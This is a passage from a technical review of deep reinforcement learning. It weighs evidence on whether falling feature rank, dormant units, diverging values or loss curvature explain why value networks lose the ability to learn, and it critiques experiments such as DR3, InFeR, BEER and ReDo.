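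The warning may also come from the growing values rather than from rank itself. In a separate set of 24 runs that diverged at higher ratios, the predicted values left their usual range before each failure. Rank left its usual range in only 14 of these runs, typically 500 steps after the values did. The researchers recorded these runs every 500 steps, so the typical delay was a single measurement and is weak evidence about the order. Still, the other ten runs diverged without a clear change in rank over the same period, so divergence did not require a fall in rank.

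The share of dormant units and the entropy rank gave different results here, although both are supposed to detect deteriorating features. In the Control Suite results of Nauman and colleagues, they had seemed closely related. Differences between methods and tasks can make two measurements correlate in pooled data even if they don't correlate among runs with the same settings.

Target-fitting capacity does not predict the score consistently across tasks either. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that higher capacity went with higher scores on some tasks and lower scores on others.

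Two papers from 2025 show that the link between rank and performance also depends on which layer or network is measured. *Hadamax Encoding* introduced an encoder that improved the Atari scores of PQN, a form of Q-learning that trains on fresh data from many parallel games. The effective rank of the new encoder's last hidden layer was almost the same as the baseline's, but in the deeper convolutional layers the baseline's rank started lower and fell more.

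*Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared ways of preserving plasticity in agents that learn several tasks at once. The methods differed clearly in measurements of the policy network, including effective rank and dormant units, but measurements of the value network showed little or no pattern. An agent with both networks can therefore have a value network that looks healthy while its policy network deteriorates, and its score depends on both.

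### Contrasts from on-policy agents

Recent work on PPO gives further examples in which rank and performance do not go together. Because PPO is on-policy, these results help more with interpreting rank than with estimating how often off-policy value networks fail.

*PRIME* (2026) describes a method for keeping groups of drones able to learn while they provide emergency communications. When the task did not change, the standard multi-agent PPO baseline kept a higher effective rank than the new method (about 9 to 10, compared with about 7), but its policies were no better. The baseline also had more dormant units (40–45%, compared with 10–18%). The paper attributes the extra rank to noisy outputs from these units. This is possible, since dormant units can still add directions to the features, but the higher rank alone does not show that noise was the source.

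*Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) compared two network designs for walking robots, a plain network and SimBa, which adds normalisation and connections that skip over layers. On three simulated robots, the entropy rank of SimBa's policy features was higher by about 22, 17 and 24, but the two designs reached comparable returns under similar conditions. A change in architecture can therefore raise the rank by about 20 without improving the agent's performance.

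The policies also differed in how they responded to changes in their observations. Averaged over all states, the entropy rank of this response was 9.77 for SimBa and 9.85 for the plain network. When the researchers separated the states by how many feet were on the ground, SimBa's rank was 1.36 higher with most feet in the air than with most feet down, compared with 0.11 higher for the plain network. Averaging over all states hid this difference. SimBa policies also moved with less jitter, which the return did not capture.

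### How few dimensions an agent needs

Low-dimensional features need not hurt performance if the remaining dimensions carry the right information. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) tested this in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* by adding a projection to the network that stays fixed during training. It maps the encoder's features, for example 256 numbers, onto k directions at right angles to one another. The layers that predict values or choose actions receive only the resulting k numbers.

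Agents usually matched the unrestricted baseline once k passed a small threshold. This was true of DQN on simple control tasks, PQN on Atari, and PPO on simulated robots and groups of manipulation tasks. The threshold depended far more on the complexity of the task than on the width of the encoder.

A small k can be enough when the network has few outputs. Suppose the optimal values are a linear function of the encoder's features, given by a matrix with one row per output. The rank r of this matrix cannot exceed the number of outputs, and Todorov and Sabatelli prove that the network can still represent those values if k is at least r. A value network with 18 actions would therefore need at most 18 dimensions for its final values, even if its encoder produced hundreds of features.

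The argument assumes that the encoder can learn to place the right information in those dimensions. It also concerns one fixed set of values, while a learning agent must represent a long series of changing ones. The experiments suggest that this is often possible in practice, because the encoder keeps training and can change what the k numbers represent. The experiments do not directly test a low srank in the last hidden layer, since the layers after the projection can be nonlinear and turn k numbers into features of higher rank.

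How a network comes to have few dimensions also matters. Todorov and Sabatelli compared two fixed projections, each passing on eight dimensions, in a PPO agent controlling a simulated humanoid. The agent learned reliably when the projection's directions were orthogonal and of equal length. With random Gaussian weights, the features grew rapidly and the agent did worse.

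## What happens when rank is changed on purpose

Agents with different ranks usually differ in other ways too, so comparing them cannot show whether low rank lowers their scores. A better test is to change only the rank. Researchers have not managed this cleanly. Their methods also change the size of the features, how similar they are across successive states, or the network's freedom to fit new values, and any of these could affect the score.

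### Evening out the singular values

Kumar and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in the 2020 paper that reported the fall in srank. Gradient descent cannot raise srank directly, because srank changes in whole-number jumps. It is highest when the singular values are roughly equal, so they added a penalty to the temporal-difference loss that pulls the largest and smallest values together:

penalty = 0.001 × (σ_max² − σ_min²)

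They computed the singular values from the features of a small batch of transitions. In the gridworld, srank declined gradually and then levelled off instead of collapsing, and the agent performed better. The penalty also raised srank in most of the offline Atari games. The table shows how the scores changed.

| Agent | Training | Games improved | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Offline, 5% of the data | 16 of 16 | +74.5% |
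| CQL | Offline, 5% of the data | 11 of 16 | +14.1% |
| Rainbow | Online, 4 updates per step | 12 of 16 | +20.6% |
| DQN | Online, high data reuse | Not given | −11.5% |

On a dataset four times as large, the penalty failed to raise srank in Pong, and the agent scored poorly. This fits the idea that the gains came from the higher rank, although this is only one game. The online results fit that idea less well, because srank fell in both DQN and Rainbow at high update-to-data ratios, but the penalty improved the performance of only one and made the other worse.

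The penalty also limits the size of the features, which could explain the gains even if rank played no part. In the earlier worked example, the largest scaled singular value was 8 and the smallest 0.005, so the difference between their squares is almost exactly 64. Halving all the features would cut this difference to 16 and leave srank at 3, while raising the smallest value would barely reduce it. The penalty's gradient with respect to each of these two values is proportional to the value's size, so it pushes the largest down 1,600 times as hard as it pushes the smallest up.

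When the singular values are this uneven, the penalty is nearly the same as a limit on the largest one. On Atari, the largest grew much faster than the rest. Large features have large dot products, so each update disturbs the values of other states more. Offline DQN may therefore have improved because its features stopped growing, which may also have raised srank.

A batch of 32 transitions, the standard size on Atari, gives a feature matrix with at most 32 nonzero singular values, however many features the network has. If the penalty used batches of this size, σ_min was the 32nd singular value. Raising it makes the 32 sampled states easier to tell apart but does not directly require the network to use hundreds of directions.

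### Holding on to the initial features

Lyle and colleagues designed InFeR (initial feature regularisation) for features that shrink towards zero when an agent rarely sees a reward. It adds k extra outputs to the network, each a linear function of the features, and trains them on targets from a saved copy of the untrained network:

InFeR loss = average over states x of Σᵢ [ gᵢ(x; θ) − β gᵢ(x; θ₀) ]²

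Here gᵢ is the i-th extra output, θ are the current weights, and θ₀ are the initial weights. The main Atari experiments used 10 extra outputs and β = 100, and added this loss to the agent's own loss with a weight of 0.1.

With β = 1, the loss would start at zero and only penalize changes to the outputs. With β = 100, an output that starts at 0.02 has a target of 2, so training first amplifies the extra outputs a hundredfold. The targets are fixed and do not depend on reward, so when the agent finds no reward, a network that outputs zero for every state no longer fits all its targets. The amplification can also raise the measured feature rank by making features larger, without adding any directions.

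InFeR raised Rainbow's average score across the 57 Atari games, mainly through games where plain Rainbow scored well below humans. The improvement was especially large in Montezuma's Revenge. Plain double DQN, which explores only by taking occasional random actions, scored zero on this game throughout training. With InFeR, it overtook plain Rainbow in the last 40 million of its 200 million frames. Over all 57 games, InFeR improved double DQN only slightly on average, with significant gains only where rewards are sparse. InFeR also slowed Rainbow's learning in some games, including Asteroids and James Bond. Feature rank tended to rise with InFeR, but not in every game.

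InFeR nearly eliminated capacity loss on the MNIST tasks, which involve no exploration. Its gain on Montezuma's Revenge is harder to interpret, because an agent that has never seen a reward has no new values to learn. The scores alone do not distinguish between two explanations. The plain agent may have occasionally reached a reward through random actions but failed to learn from it, in which case preserved capacity would explain the gain. Alternatively, InFeR may have changed the predicted values enough to make the agent behave differently and find rewards more often.

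Lyle and colleagues ran two checks on how InFeR works. One tested whether it helps by preserving a varied set of features for the final layer. If so, supplying such features directly should help as much. They joined the outputs of an untrained network to Rainbow's own features and trained the final layer on both, but these agents scored about the same as plain Rainbow.

Adding random features comes closer than the other experiments to changing rank alone, since it gives the final layer more directions and interferes little with the features the network learns. The result suggests that a shortage of directions in the final layer did not limit Rainbow's performance. However, random features may be a poor substitute for learned ones, because they separate states by appearance regardless of value, and the final layer learns from them slowly if they are small in magnitude.

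The other check concerned the games where InFeR did harm. InFeR's ten extra outputs can directly protect at most 10 of the 512 feature directions, so a larger effect on rank must come from changes to the earlier layers. Lyle and colleagues suspected that these changes also left the network less able to fit new values, and that a wider layer would reduce the problem. They doubled the width of the last hidden layer and compared Rainbow with and without InFeR again. The gap narrowed in some games and disappeared or reversed in others. Keeping old features can therefore use capacity that the agent needs for new ones.

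### Penalising the dot products

The penalty that Kumar and colleagues proposed in *DR3* contains no measure of rank. It adds up the dot products between the features on the two sides of each bootstrapped update:

DR3 penalty = c₀ × Σ φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′)

The coefficient c₀ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is a simplified way to cancel the term that, in the paper's theory, makes temporal-difference learning favour large dot products.

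The DR3 experiments cover 17 Atari games and two offline methods, CQL and REM. The table gives normalised scores averaged over all of training, which lowers the score of an agent that learns a game and then loses the ability. The 1% and 5% datasets are random samples of the replay data. The 10% dataset is the first tenth of that data, from when the data-collecting agent still played badly.

| Data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
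|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

In all six comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals with and without DR3 do not overlap. Kumar and colleagues report overall gains of 25% for CQL and 160% for REM, which match the average percentage gains across the three datasets. The REM figure depends heavily on the smallest dataset, where the score quadrupled from a very low starting point. On the 10% dataset, REM's score rose by 38%.

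DR3 also slowed the decline of agents that started from a good solution. On Asterix, CQL's score fell from about 5,000 to about 2,000 without DR3, but only to about 4,300 with it. Kumar and colleagues also used a fixed dataset to train agents to move a simulated four-legged robot through mazes. They trained for up to three million updates at triple the usual learning rate to see whether the agents would deteriorate. In the two large mazes, CQL's final scores were near zero without DR3 and 26 and 28 with it. These results average only three runs each.

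With CQL and DQN, DR3 also usually prevented srank from collapsing, although it could have lowered the dot products just by shrinking the features, which leaves srank unchanged. With REM, DR3 lowered srank but still raised the score, so an agent can gain from DR3 without any rise in rank. Kumar and colleagues suspect that plain REM's randomised targets kept its features varied without making them useful. REM's srank did not collapse with or without DR3, so the result is compatible with the view that a very low srank does harm.

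DR3 raised CQL's median score by 31.5%, compared with 14.1% for the penalty on singular values. The second figure comes from the earlier paper, so the two penalties were not tested in the same experiment. Even so, DR3, which does not target rank, appears to have worked better than the penalty designed to raise it.

Besides changing the dot products, DR3 usually made successive features less similar in direction. It also made agents less sensitive to changes in their later layers. When Kumar and colleagues reset one of these layers to its initial weights, agents with DR3 lost less of their score than agents without it. Zhang, Bengio and Singer had reported similar robustness in supervised networks in 2019. DR3 may therefore improve learning in ways that neither the dot products nor srank measure.

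A loss that keeps features distinct can make an agent perform worse. Gulcehre and colleagues trained offline agents with CURL, a contrastive loss that gives similar features to two random crops of the same screen and different features to different screens. When this loss had a large weight, srank stayed high but scores fell. A value network probably needs to do more than tell screens apart, and a strong contrastive loss may leave it less capacity to group states by value.

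### Adjusting rank to the rewards

He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adaptive Regularization of Representation Rank as an Implicit Constraint of Bellman Equation* that continually increasing rank makes the value function needlessly complex. Their penalty, BEER, separates successive features only when the Bellman equation requires it.

To see when that is, suppose that a network satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. Then w · φ = r + γ w · φ′, where φ and φ′ are the features on the two sides of the update (φ′ is an average if several next pairs are possible). Moving the last term to the left gives w · (φ − γφ′) = r. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

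‖φ − γφ′‖ ≥ |r| / ‖w‖

The features must be at least this far apart for the final layer to account for the reward. Squaring both sides and expanding the left one gives an upper limit on the cosine similarity:

cos(φ, φ′) ≤ ( ‖φ‖² + γ²‖φ′‖² − r²/‖w‖² ) / ( 2γ ‖φ‖ ‖φ′‖ )

BEER penalises only the amount by which the similarity exceeds this limit. For example, if both feature vectors have length 1, the final-layer weights have length 10, the reward is 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.995. If the two vectors were identical, φ − γφ′ would have a length of only 0.01, and the final layer could account for a reward of at most 0.1.

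When a transition has zero reward, BEER's limit on cosine similarity is at least 1. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so BEER has no effect on these transitions. It is therefore unlikely to remedy the collapse that Lyle and colleagues saw in games where the agent rarely finds a reward. An agent whose predictions satisfied the Bellman equation would never exceed the limit, so exceeding it is also a sign that the network is fitting its values badly. Any method that improves the fit could reduce the violations, even if it does not aim to change the rank.

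He et al. first added BEER to DQN on two small tasks and measured feature rank with the usual cutoff of 0.01. BEER ended with a lower rank than both plain DQN and InFeR on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, but a higher rank than both in a 20-state gridworld. It performed better and predicted values more accurately on both tasks, though on Lunar Lander its predictions were clearly more accurate only late in training.

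The BEER paper concludes that its method adapts the rank to the task. The results are evidence against the idea that a higher rank is always better. But the penalty has no term that favours a low rank, so it does not explain why the rank on Lunar Lander fell below that of plain DQN. The predictions may have improved for another reason, and that improvement may have lowered the rank.

BEER's largest gains came on 12 difficult simulated control tasks. The comparison included SAC and TD3, another actor-critic method for continuous actions.

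| Method | Average best score on 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| BEER | 535.8 |
| SAC | 335.0 |
| InFeR | 272.2 |
| TD3 | 265.4 |
| DR3 | 223.3 |

DR3's penalty contains no rank term, and adding it to REM lowered srank, yet He et al. treat DR3 as a method that maximises rank without limit. They also tested DR3 in online learning, although Kumar et al. designed it for fixed datasets.

The comparison between BEER and TD3 also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because He et al. added BEER to a simpler agent that lacks some of TD3's safeguards, such as using the lower of two value predictions in the target. They regard the comparison as a natural test of the penalty because TD3 is normally stronger than the simpler agent. But a safeguard that lowers predicted values can also discourage exploration, so the simpler agent might do better on some tasks even without BEER.

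Their test of different penalty strengths leaves this possibility open. On four of the tasks, BEER averaged 605 with its usual coefficient of 0.001 and 603 with a coefficient ten times smaller, while TD3 averaged 384. A weak penalty may be enough to enforce the limit, but the test has no run with a coefficient of zero, which would show how much of the advantage remains without BEER. Large coefficients hurt performance, and at 10 the average fell to 27.

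Measurements of the limit itself give BEER some support. On three of these four tasks, only BEER consistently stayed within the limit, and it scored best. On the fourth, all the methods stayed within the limit and their scores differed little.

### Low-rank weights are not low-rank features

Other researchers have improved value networks by restricting the rank of their weights or weight updates. These results can be consistent with the concern about low-rank features because a weight matrix and a feature matrix can have very different ranks.

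A layer with rank-one weights can produce features of higher rank. Suppose it receives a single number x and has three rectifiers, which output x, x − 1 and x − 2, or zero if the result is negative. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 then have the features (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), which together have rank three. A layer with full-rank weights can also produce features that all point the same way. This happens if all its inputs are positive multiples of the same vector and its rectifiers have no constant terms.

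Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, restricted weight updates in the value networks of actor-critic agents. They replaced each large weight matrix W in the networks' main blocks with

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ holds random weights that never change. Training adjusts only A and B, and the product BA can have rank at most r, the number of rows in A. In one of the larger networks, a single matrix has 4,096 × 1,024 weights, or about 4.2 million. With r = 96, A and B together have about 490,000, so training adjusts 12% as many numbers.

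The combined weights still have a high rank. W₀ has rank 1,024 by default, and adding a matrix of rank 96 can lower that by at most 96, to 928, so the restriction does not force the features into few directions. It limits how far training can move the weights from their random starting point, which makes the method more like InFeR than feature rank collapse.

A small experiment suggests why this might help. Zhuang and colleagues trained networks to estimate the value of a policy that always moves right along a chain of 15 states, using 500 transitions from an agent that moved at random. When the targets were the exact values, the unrestricted network had the lowest error. When the targets were bootstrapped, networks with low-rank updates had lower error than the unrestricted one, and r = 1 had the lowest. Limiting the updates made the network worse at fitting correct targets, but it apparently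 also kept the network from fitting as much of the error in bootstrapped targets.

In larger experiments on locomotion and robot control, low-rank updates gave the best or nearly the best returns on most tasks. They usually outperformed both ordinary training and randomly pruned networks with a similar number of trainable weights. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting. To test this, they measured the temporal-difference error on transitions held out of training. On a task in which a simulated dog runs, low-rank updates gave both the lowest error and the highest return. On a humanoid walking task, they gave the highest return but not the lowest error, so reduced overfitting does not fully account for the gains.

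They also removed W₀, and removing it limits the rank of the weights. Returns dropped substantially in a small network, but the difference was smaller in a larger one. The larger network's features still did not have to be low-rank, because skip connections carried information past the restricted layers. The main results concern returns and losses, so they provide little evidence about feature rank.

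### A fixed limit on dimension

Todorov and Sabatelli did limit the dimension of the features, using the fixed projection that passes only k numbers to the later layers. Two numbers were enough for DQN on simple control tasks. They gave the restricted agents the settings that worked best for the unrestricted agent, rather than tuning them to make up for the smaller k. Most of their larger experiments used PPO or PQN, which learn from fresh data, so those experiments are less informative about networks that reuse a replay buffer.

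They also found that the projection tended to go with a higher effective rank and steadier feature sizes. A network can lose most of its dimensions and still gain effective rank, because effective rank depends on how evenly the network uses its directions. Eight equally strong directions have an entropy rank of 8, while a layer of 512 features with one singular value of 10 and 511 of 0.005 has an entropy rank of only about 5.9.

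Their comparison with a random Gaussian projection, which made the features grow and the agent do worse, is weaker evidence that orthogonality helps than it appears. Under plain gradient descent, each update to the layer before a fixed projection B changes the projected features, and B scales that change by BᵀB. If the columns of B are orthogonal and have length 1, the change keeps its original size. A 256 × 8 matrix of standard Gaussian numbers has columns about 16 long, so it makes the change roughly 256 times larger. The scaling also varies between directions, but typically only by about a factor of two. Unless the researchers rescaled the Gaussian matrix, the larger updates alone could have caused the instability.

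### Rank and feature size

The table sorts the experiments in which researchers reported clear changes in both rank and score.

| | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Rank rose | Singular-value penalty on most offline Atari games; DR3 with CQL and DQN; BEER in the gridworld | Strong CURL loss |
| Rank fell | DR3 with REM; BEER on Lunar Lander | None |

Raising rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better score. These experiments don't show whether a severe collapse does harm, because neither of the agents whose rank fell had a collapsed spectrum. Testing that would require reducing a successful agent's srank to a few directions without changing the size of its features or killing its units. The fixed-projection experiment comes closest, but it does not cap the rank of the last hidden layer.

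Feature size may explain more of the successes than rank does. In offline Atari agents, the largest singular values grow out of proportion to the rest, and both the singular-value penalty and DR3 restrain this growth. In the model of agents without rewards, the features shrink towards zero, and InFeR amplifies them. Correcting either problem could improve learning, with a change in rank as a side effect. This explanation would also account for why adding random features to Rainbow did not help, since they did not correct the size of its learned features.

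This explanation is untested and incomplete, since DR3 also changed the direction of the features, and InFeR helped on MNIST, where the targets were not sparse. A direct test would apply each penalty while holding every state's features at a fixed length throughout training. Any remaining gain would have to come from changes in direction. Layer normalisation comes fairly close to fixing the length in this way.

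## Other explanations for a value network that stops learning

Researchers have also blamed diverging values, large targets, inactive units, the shape of the loss and the dilution of new data in a large replay buffer. These problems often appear together with low rank, so the most informative evidence comes from networks that have one problem without the others.

### Values that diverge

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* introduces a method that holds every state's features at a fixed length. The paper re-examines the primacy bias, a 2022 finding that agents learn poorly after making too many updates on their first data. Nikishin and colleagues, who found and named the bias, attributed it to overfitting.

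In the new experiment, SAC agents collected 1,000 transitions on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on those transitions before normal training resumed. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agents' value predictions started at a reasonable level and then grew drastically. More of these early updates led to larger predictions and lower returns.

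Overfitting does not explain this well. An overfitted network would predict accurate values for its training data, but these networks' predictions were far too high even on the transitions they had trained on. The divergence probably begins with overestimated values for actions missing from the data. Keeping the policy close to the stored actions made the values grow much less, although they still grew.

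Diverging values can delay learning without a collapse in rank. Some agents only had to unlearn the inflated values before they could make progress, but this took a long time. In others, the values dropped abruptly from very high to very low, and the networks lost rank at the same time.

To prevent the divergence, the researchers divided each feature vector by its length:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) / ‖φ(s, a)‖

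When the features are normalised to unit length, the prediction can never exceed the length of the final layer's weight vector w, so only that layer can raise the scale of the values. An agent with normalised features that was given 100,000 early updates began learning immediately afterwards. On 15 simulated control tasks, agents with normalised features and 8 updates per step did about as well as ordinary agents with 32 updates per step and periodic resets.

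This supports the idea that the size of the features matters more than their rank. However, it does not separate the effects of large features from those of large predicted values, because the normalisation limits both.

### Large targets

A value network's predictions can also be large because the true values are large. In the image-classification task from the capacity tests, an agent earns 1 for choosing the right label and then sees a random new image. With γ = 0.99, the right action is worth 100 and every wrong action is worth 99, so the network has to represent a difference of 1 on top of a constant of 99.

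In 2024, Lyle and colleagues investigated why adding a large constant to a network's targets makes it worse at fitting new targets. They trained networks without bootstrapping and computed the singular values of the last hidden layer's features on 128 images. As the constant rose from 0 to 100, the largest singular value rose from roughly 10³ to 10⁸. The final layer's bias term could have supplied the constant, but training made little use of it. Instead, one feature direction came to represent the constant and grew much larger than the others. Large targets with a mean of zero did not cause the same loss of capacity.

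Such a direction lowers srank even if no other direction shrinks. It might explain part of the fall in offline Atari agents, whose largest singular values grew far faster than the rest. But srank rose when Kumar and colleagues trained on Monte Carlo returns, which also have a positive average in games such as Breakout and Seaquest. Bootstrapped values may have grown well above the real returns, in which case the explanation could still hold for DQN. The explanation fits CQL less well, because CQL lost rank despite a penalty against overestimated values.

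Lyle and colleagues identify other causes that can act independently. One is that rectifier units receive only positive inputs and pass them on unchanged. A network with many such units becomes nearly linear and can represent fewer functions. Every unit is still active and passes back gradients, so counting dormant units would not reveal the problem. Another is that the weights grow, which tends to make the loss more sensitive to small changes in them.

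If several causes can act separately, fixing one may leave the others in place. In classification tests with changing labels, the best combination was layer normalisation with an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small. But the penalty interfered with learning when applied to value networks on Atari games. In the agents examined on one of those games, Seaquest, the weights had grown far less than in the classification tests.

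### Dormant units

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined a score for how active a unit is relative to its layer:

sᵢ = (unit i's average absolute output) / (the mean of these averages over all units in the layer)

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. With τ = 0, only dead units count as dormant. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 to study how dormancy develops and usually τ = 0.1 to decide which units to repair.

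Suppose four units have average outputs of 8, 6, 1.92 and 0.08. The layer average is 4, so their scores are 2, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02. The last unit is dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0. If the first unit's average output grew to 800, the layer average would rise to 202 and the other three units would all be dormant at τ = 0.1, although their outputs had not changed. At positive thresholds, the score is therefore sensitive to growth in one part of the layer, as srank is.

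In DQN agents on Atari, the share of dead units rose throughout training, and it rose faster with more updates per environment step. Two comparisons point to changing targets as the main cause:

- **Image classification:** The share fell when the labels stayed fixed. It rose when the researchers shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, with sharp increases at each shuffle.
- **Offline DQN:** The share rose on a fixed dataset with ordinary bootstrapped targets, but fell on the same kind of data with fixed random targets.

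These results differ from those of the gridworld controls, where srank fell little or not at all when exact values changed with the policy. The two findings are compatible because shuffling labels is a much more abrupt change than updating a policy. They also suggest that dead units and low rank can have different causes.

Dormant units contribute little to an agent's current behaviour. Most stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not change the scores, so any harm must come from what they fail to learn. To test this, Sokar and colleagues took a DQN with many dormant units and trained it to reproduce the predictions of a better agent. The DQN got worse as training went on, while a new network steadily improved. But the two networks differed in all their weights, so dormancy may not have been the reason.

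The repair method ReDo checks for dormant units every 1,000 updates. It gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's predictions barely change. On 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the drop in DQN's scores at higher update-to-data ratios. Resetting random units or the most active ones instead made performance collapse.

A shortage of active units probably doesn't fully explain the gains from ReDo. When Sokar and colleagues made the layers four times as wide, the share of dormant units stayed about the same, so the wider network had roughly four times as many active units. It still scored far below the standard-width network with ReDo. ReDo may help by steadily supplying fresh units, which can learn in ways that heavily trained units cannot.

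Preventing rank collapse does not explain ReDo's effect either, at least in Demon Attack, the one game where the researchers measured srank. In a layer of 512 units, srank was 471 with ReDo and 449 without it, so the agents had lost little rank even without ReDo.

### 612 runs with wide value networks

Bu and colleagues measured values, rank and dormancy in the same agents. Their 612 training runs, mostly of SAC, used wide value networks without normalisation. A run stopped automatically if the value network's loss exceeded 10⁸ or its average absolute prediction exceeded 10⁶. Of the 157 runs that stopped this way, 155 reached the loss limit first, usually when the predictions were in the hundreds of thousands.

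The HalfCheetah agents that kept learning with over three quarters of their units dormant are the clearest case of dormant units without diverging value predictions, because their predictions stayed in the hundreds. Their early loss of rank didn't stop them learning either.

The earlier comparison of AUCs showed that, on Walker2d and Ant, growth in the predictions between steps 5,000 and 15,000 and the fall in rank after learning began were both useful warning signs of divergence. The share of dormant units was not, with AUCs of only 0.38 and 0.37.

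Those last two figures are below 0.5 because of how the predictions were tested, not because dormant units protect a network. The prediction for each run came from a model fitted to all the other runs. On Walker2d, 31 of 64 runs diverged, so the divergence rate among the other runs is 30 of 63 when the held-out run diverged and 31 of 63 when it did not. A model with no useful information therefore assigns a slightly lower risk to the runs that diverged. Without holding runs out, the AUCs for dormancy were 0.53 and 0.43, close to chance.

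Early growth in the predictions was a warning sign well before training failed. In a typical Walker2d run that later diverged, the predictions at step 15,000 still had to grow 122-fold before training stopped. However, early growth predicted divergence less well on three later sets of Walker2d runs, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.88 on the runs the researchers had used to choose the measurement window.

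Value growth and rank loss were correlated (0.59 on Walker2d and 0.95 on Ant), so the results do not show that growing values cause divergence while falling rank merely accompanies it. HalfCheetah does not separate the two either, because rank there fell only slightly once learning had begun. The HalfCheetah results show that a network can still learn after the initial loss of rank, but they provide little evidence about the later loss that Kumar and colleagues considered harmful.

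The paper's title also includes the claim that growing values are not recoverable, but some of its runs contradict this. The researchers continued eight Ant runs for up to 200,000 steps, and four never reached the stopping limits. In those four, the average prediction peaked between about 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold without any intervention. The other four ended when they reached the limits, so no one knows whether they would have recovered.

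An agent can also fail without reaching the limits. In one of four HalfCheetah runs that continued to 200,000 steps, predictions grew to about 6,200 and the return fell from a best of 932 to −355, but training never stopped automatically.

The setup limits how far these findings apply. The researchers chose wide networks without normalisation because those networks diverged often enough to study, while the standard networks they tried did not. Returns were low on every task. Early growth did not clearly predict divergence in TD3 (AUC 0.63, with a wide margin of error). At least 67 of the 612 runs repeat or continue other runs, so fewer than 612 are independent.

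### Layer normalisation and resets

Bu and colleagues also trained 32 pairs of Walker2d agents at 4 updates per step. Both agents in a pair had the same random seed, but only one had layer normalisation in its value network. The table gives medians except in the first row.

| Measurement | Ordinary network | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that diverged by step 80,000 | 17 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
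| Largest average prediction | 182,000 | 5,190 |
| Share of dormant units at the end | 83% | 0% |
| Fall in entropy rank after learning began | 25% | 5% |
| Return in the 15 pairs without divergence | 252 | 85 |

Layer normalisation reduced all three problems at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the divergence. It also lowered the return to about a third over this short period, even though the network was healthier by all these measures. The normalised agents may have needed longer to learn, since researchers often train SAC for a million steps or more.

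Layer normalisation has usually helped. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues added it to double DQN without changing any other setting, and scores improved across much of the 57-game Atari benchmark. Their 2024 paper reports modest gains for Rainbow and an almost uniform improvement for SAC on the DeepMind Control Suite. These gains do not show what caused the original difficulty, because normalisation affects feature size, dead units and the shape of the loss all at once.

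The effects of resets are similarly hard to interpret. Bu and colleagues reset the value networks' weights every 8,000 steps in some HalfCheetah agents that made 16 updates per step. Over the last 10,000 of 60,000 steps, the median return was 877 with resets and 491 without, and the agent with resets was ahead in all six pairs. Returns dropped after each reset, so the lead over steps 20,000 to 60,000 was smaller and could have been chance.

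The agents without resets were still learning, but evidently less than they could have, so the collapse in their networks may have held them back. A reset removes dormant units, restores rank, shrinks the predictions and clears the optimiser's averages, so the gain could have come from any of these changes. However, resets lowered performance on most tasks in the SAC experiments of Sokar and colleagues, which used smaller networks and also reset the policy.

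### Tests for a single cause

Bu and colleagues compared runs with identical settings. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues had asked more broadly whether any simple measurement accounts for capacity loss across different tasks. They trained 128 DQN agents on versions of the image-classification task, varying the images, rewards, optimisers and random seeds. During training they recorded four measurements of each network and tested how well it could fit new random targets.

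If a measurement reflected the underlying cause, they reasoned, its correlation with target-fitting ability should have the same sign everywhere. None of the four passed:

| Measurement | What reversed the sign of its correlation |
|---|---|
| Feature rank | The reward structure |
| Number of inactive units | The reward structure |
| Size of the weights | The type of image |
| Rank of the weight matrices | The type of image |

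Most of the correlations were weak, and many tasks had none. This is strong evidence against using any of these measurements as a general indicator of whether a network can still learn.

The lack of a consistent correlation between learning ability and properties such as weight size or feature rank is only limited evidence that none of these properties is a cause. Lyle and colleagues explained why in 2024, using weight size as an example. Growing weights can make a network harder to train, but once most of its units are stuck, little gradient reaches the weights and they stop growing. The worst networks may then have smaller weights than networks that still learn fairly well, so weight size can impair learning without correlating consistently with it. The same could be true of rank if, for example, low rank did harm in some tasks, while rewards in other tasks required many different features,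 which raised the rank but made learning harder.

### Curvature of the loss

After these largely negative results, Lyle and colleagues examined the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction in weight space. Learning is slow if the eigenvalues differ greatly, because a step small enough to avoid overshooting in the direction of highest curvature makes little progress in flat directions.

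For the final layer, this is closely related to feature rank. Suppose one output has fixed targets and the loss is half the average squared error. The Hessian for its weights is then ΦᵀΦ/n, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the scaled singular values. In the earlier example, the scaled singular values were 8, 1.5, 0.42, 0.075 and 0.005, so the eigenvalues run from 64 down to 0.000025. With a step size of 1/64, plain gradient descent removes the error in the steepest direction in one step, but it takes about 7,900 steps to halve the error in the fourth direction and about 1.8 million in the fifth.

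An uneven feature spectrum is one source of bad curvature, but the earlier layers can also have bad curvature. This could explain why a network with a high feature rank sometimes fits new targets poorly.

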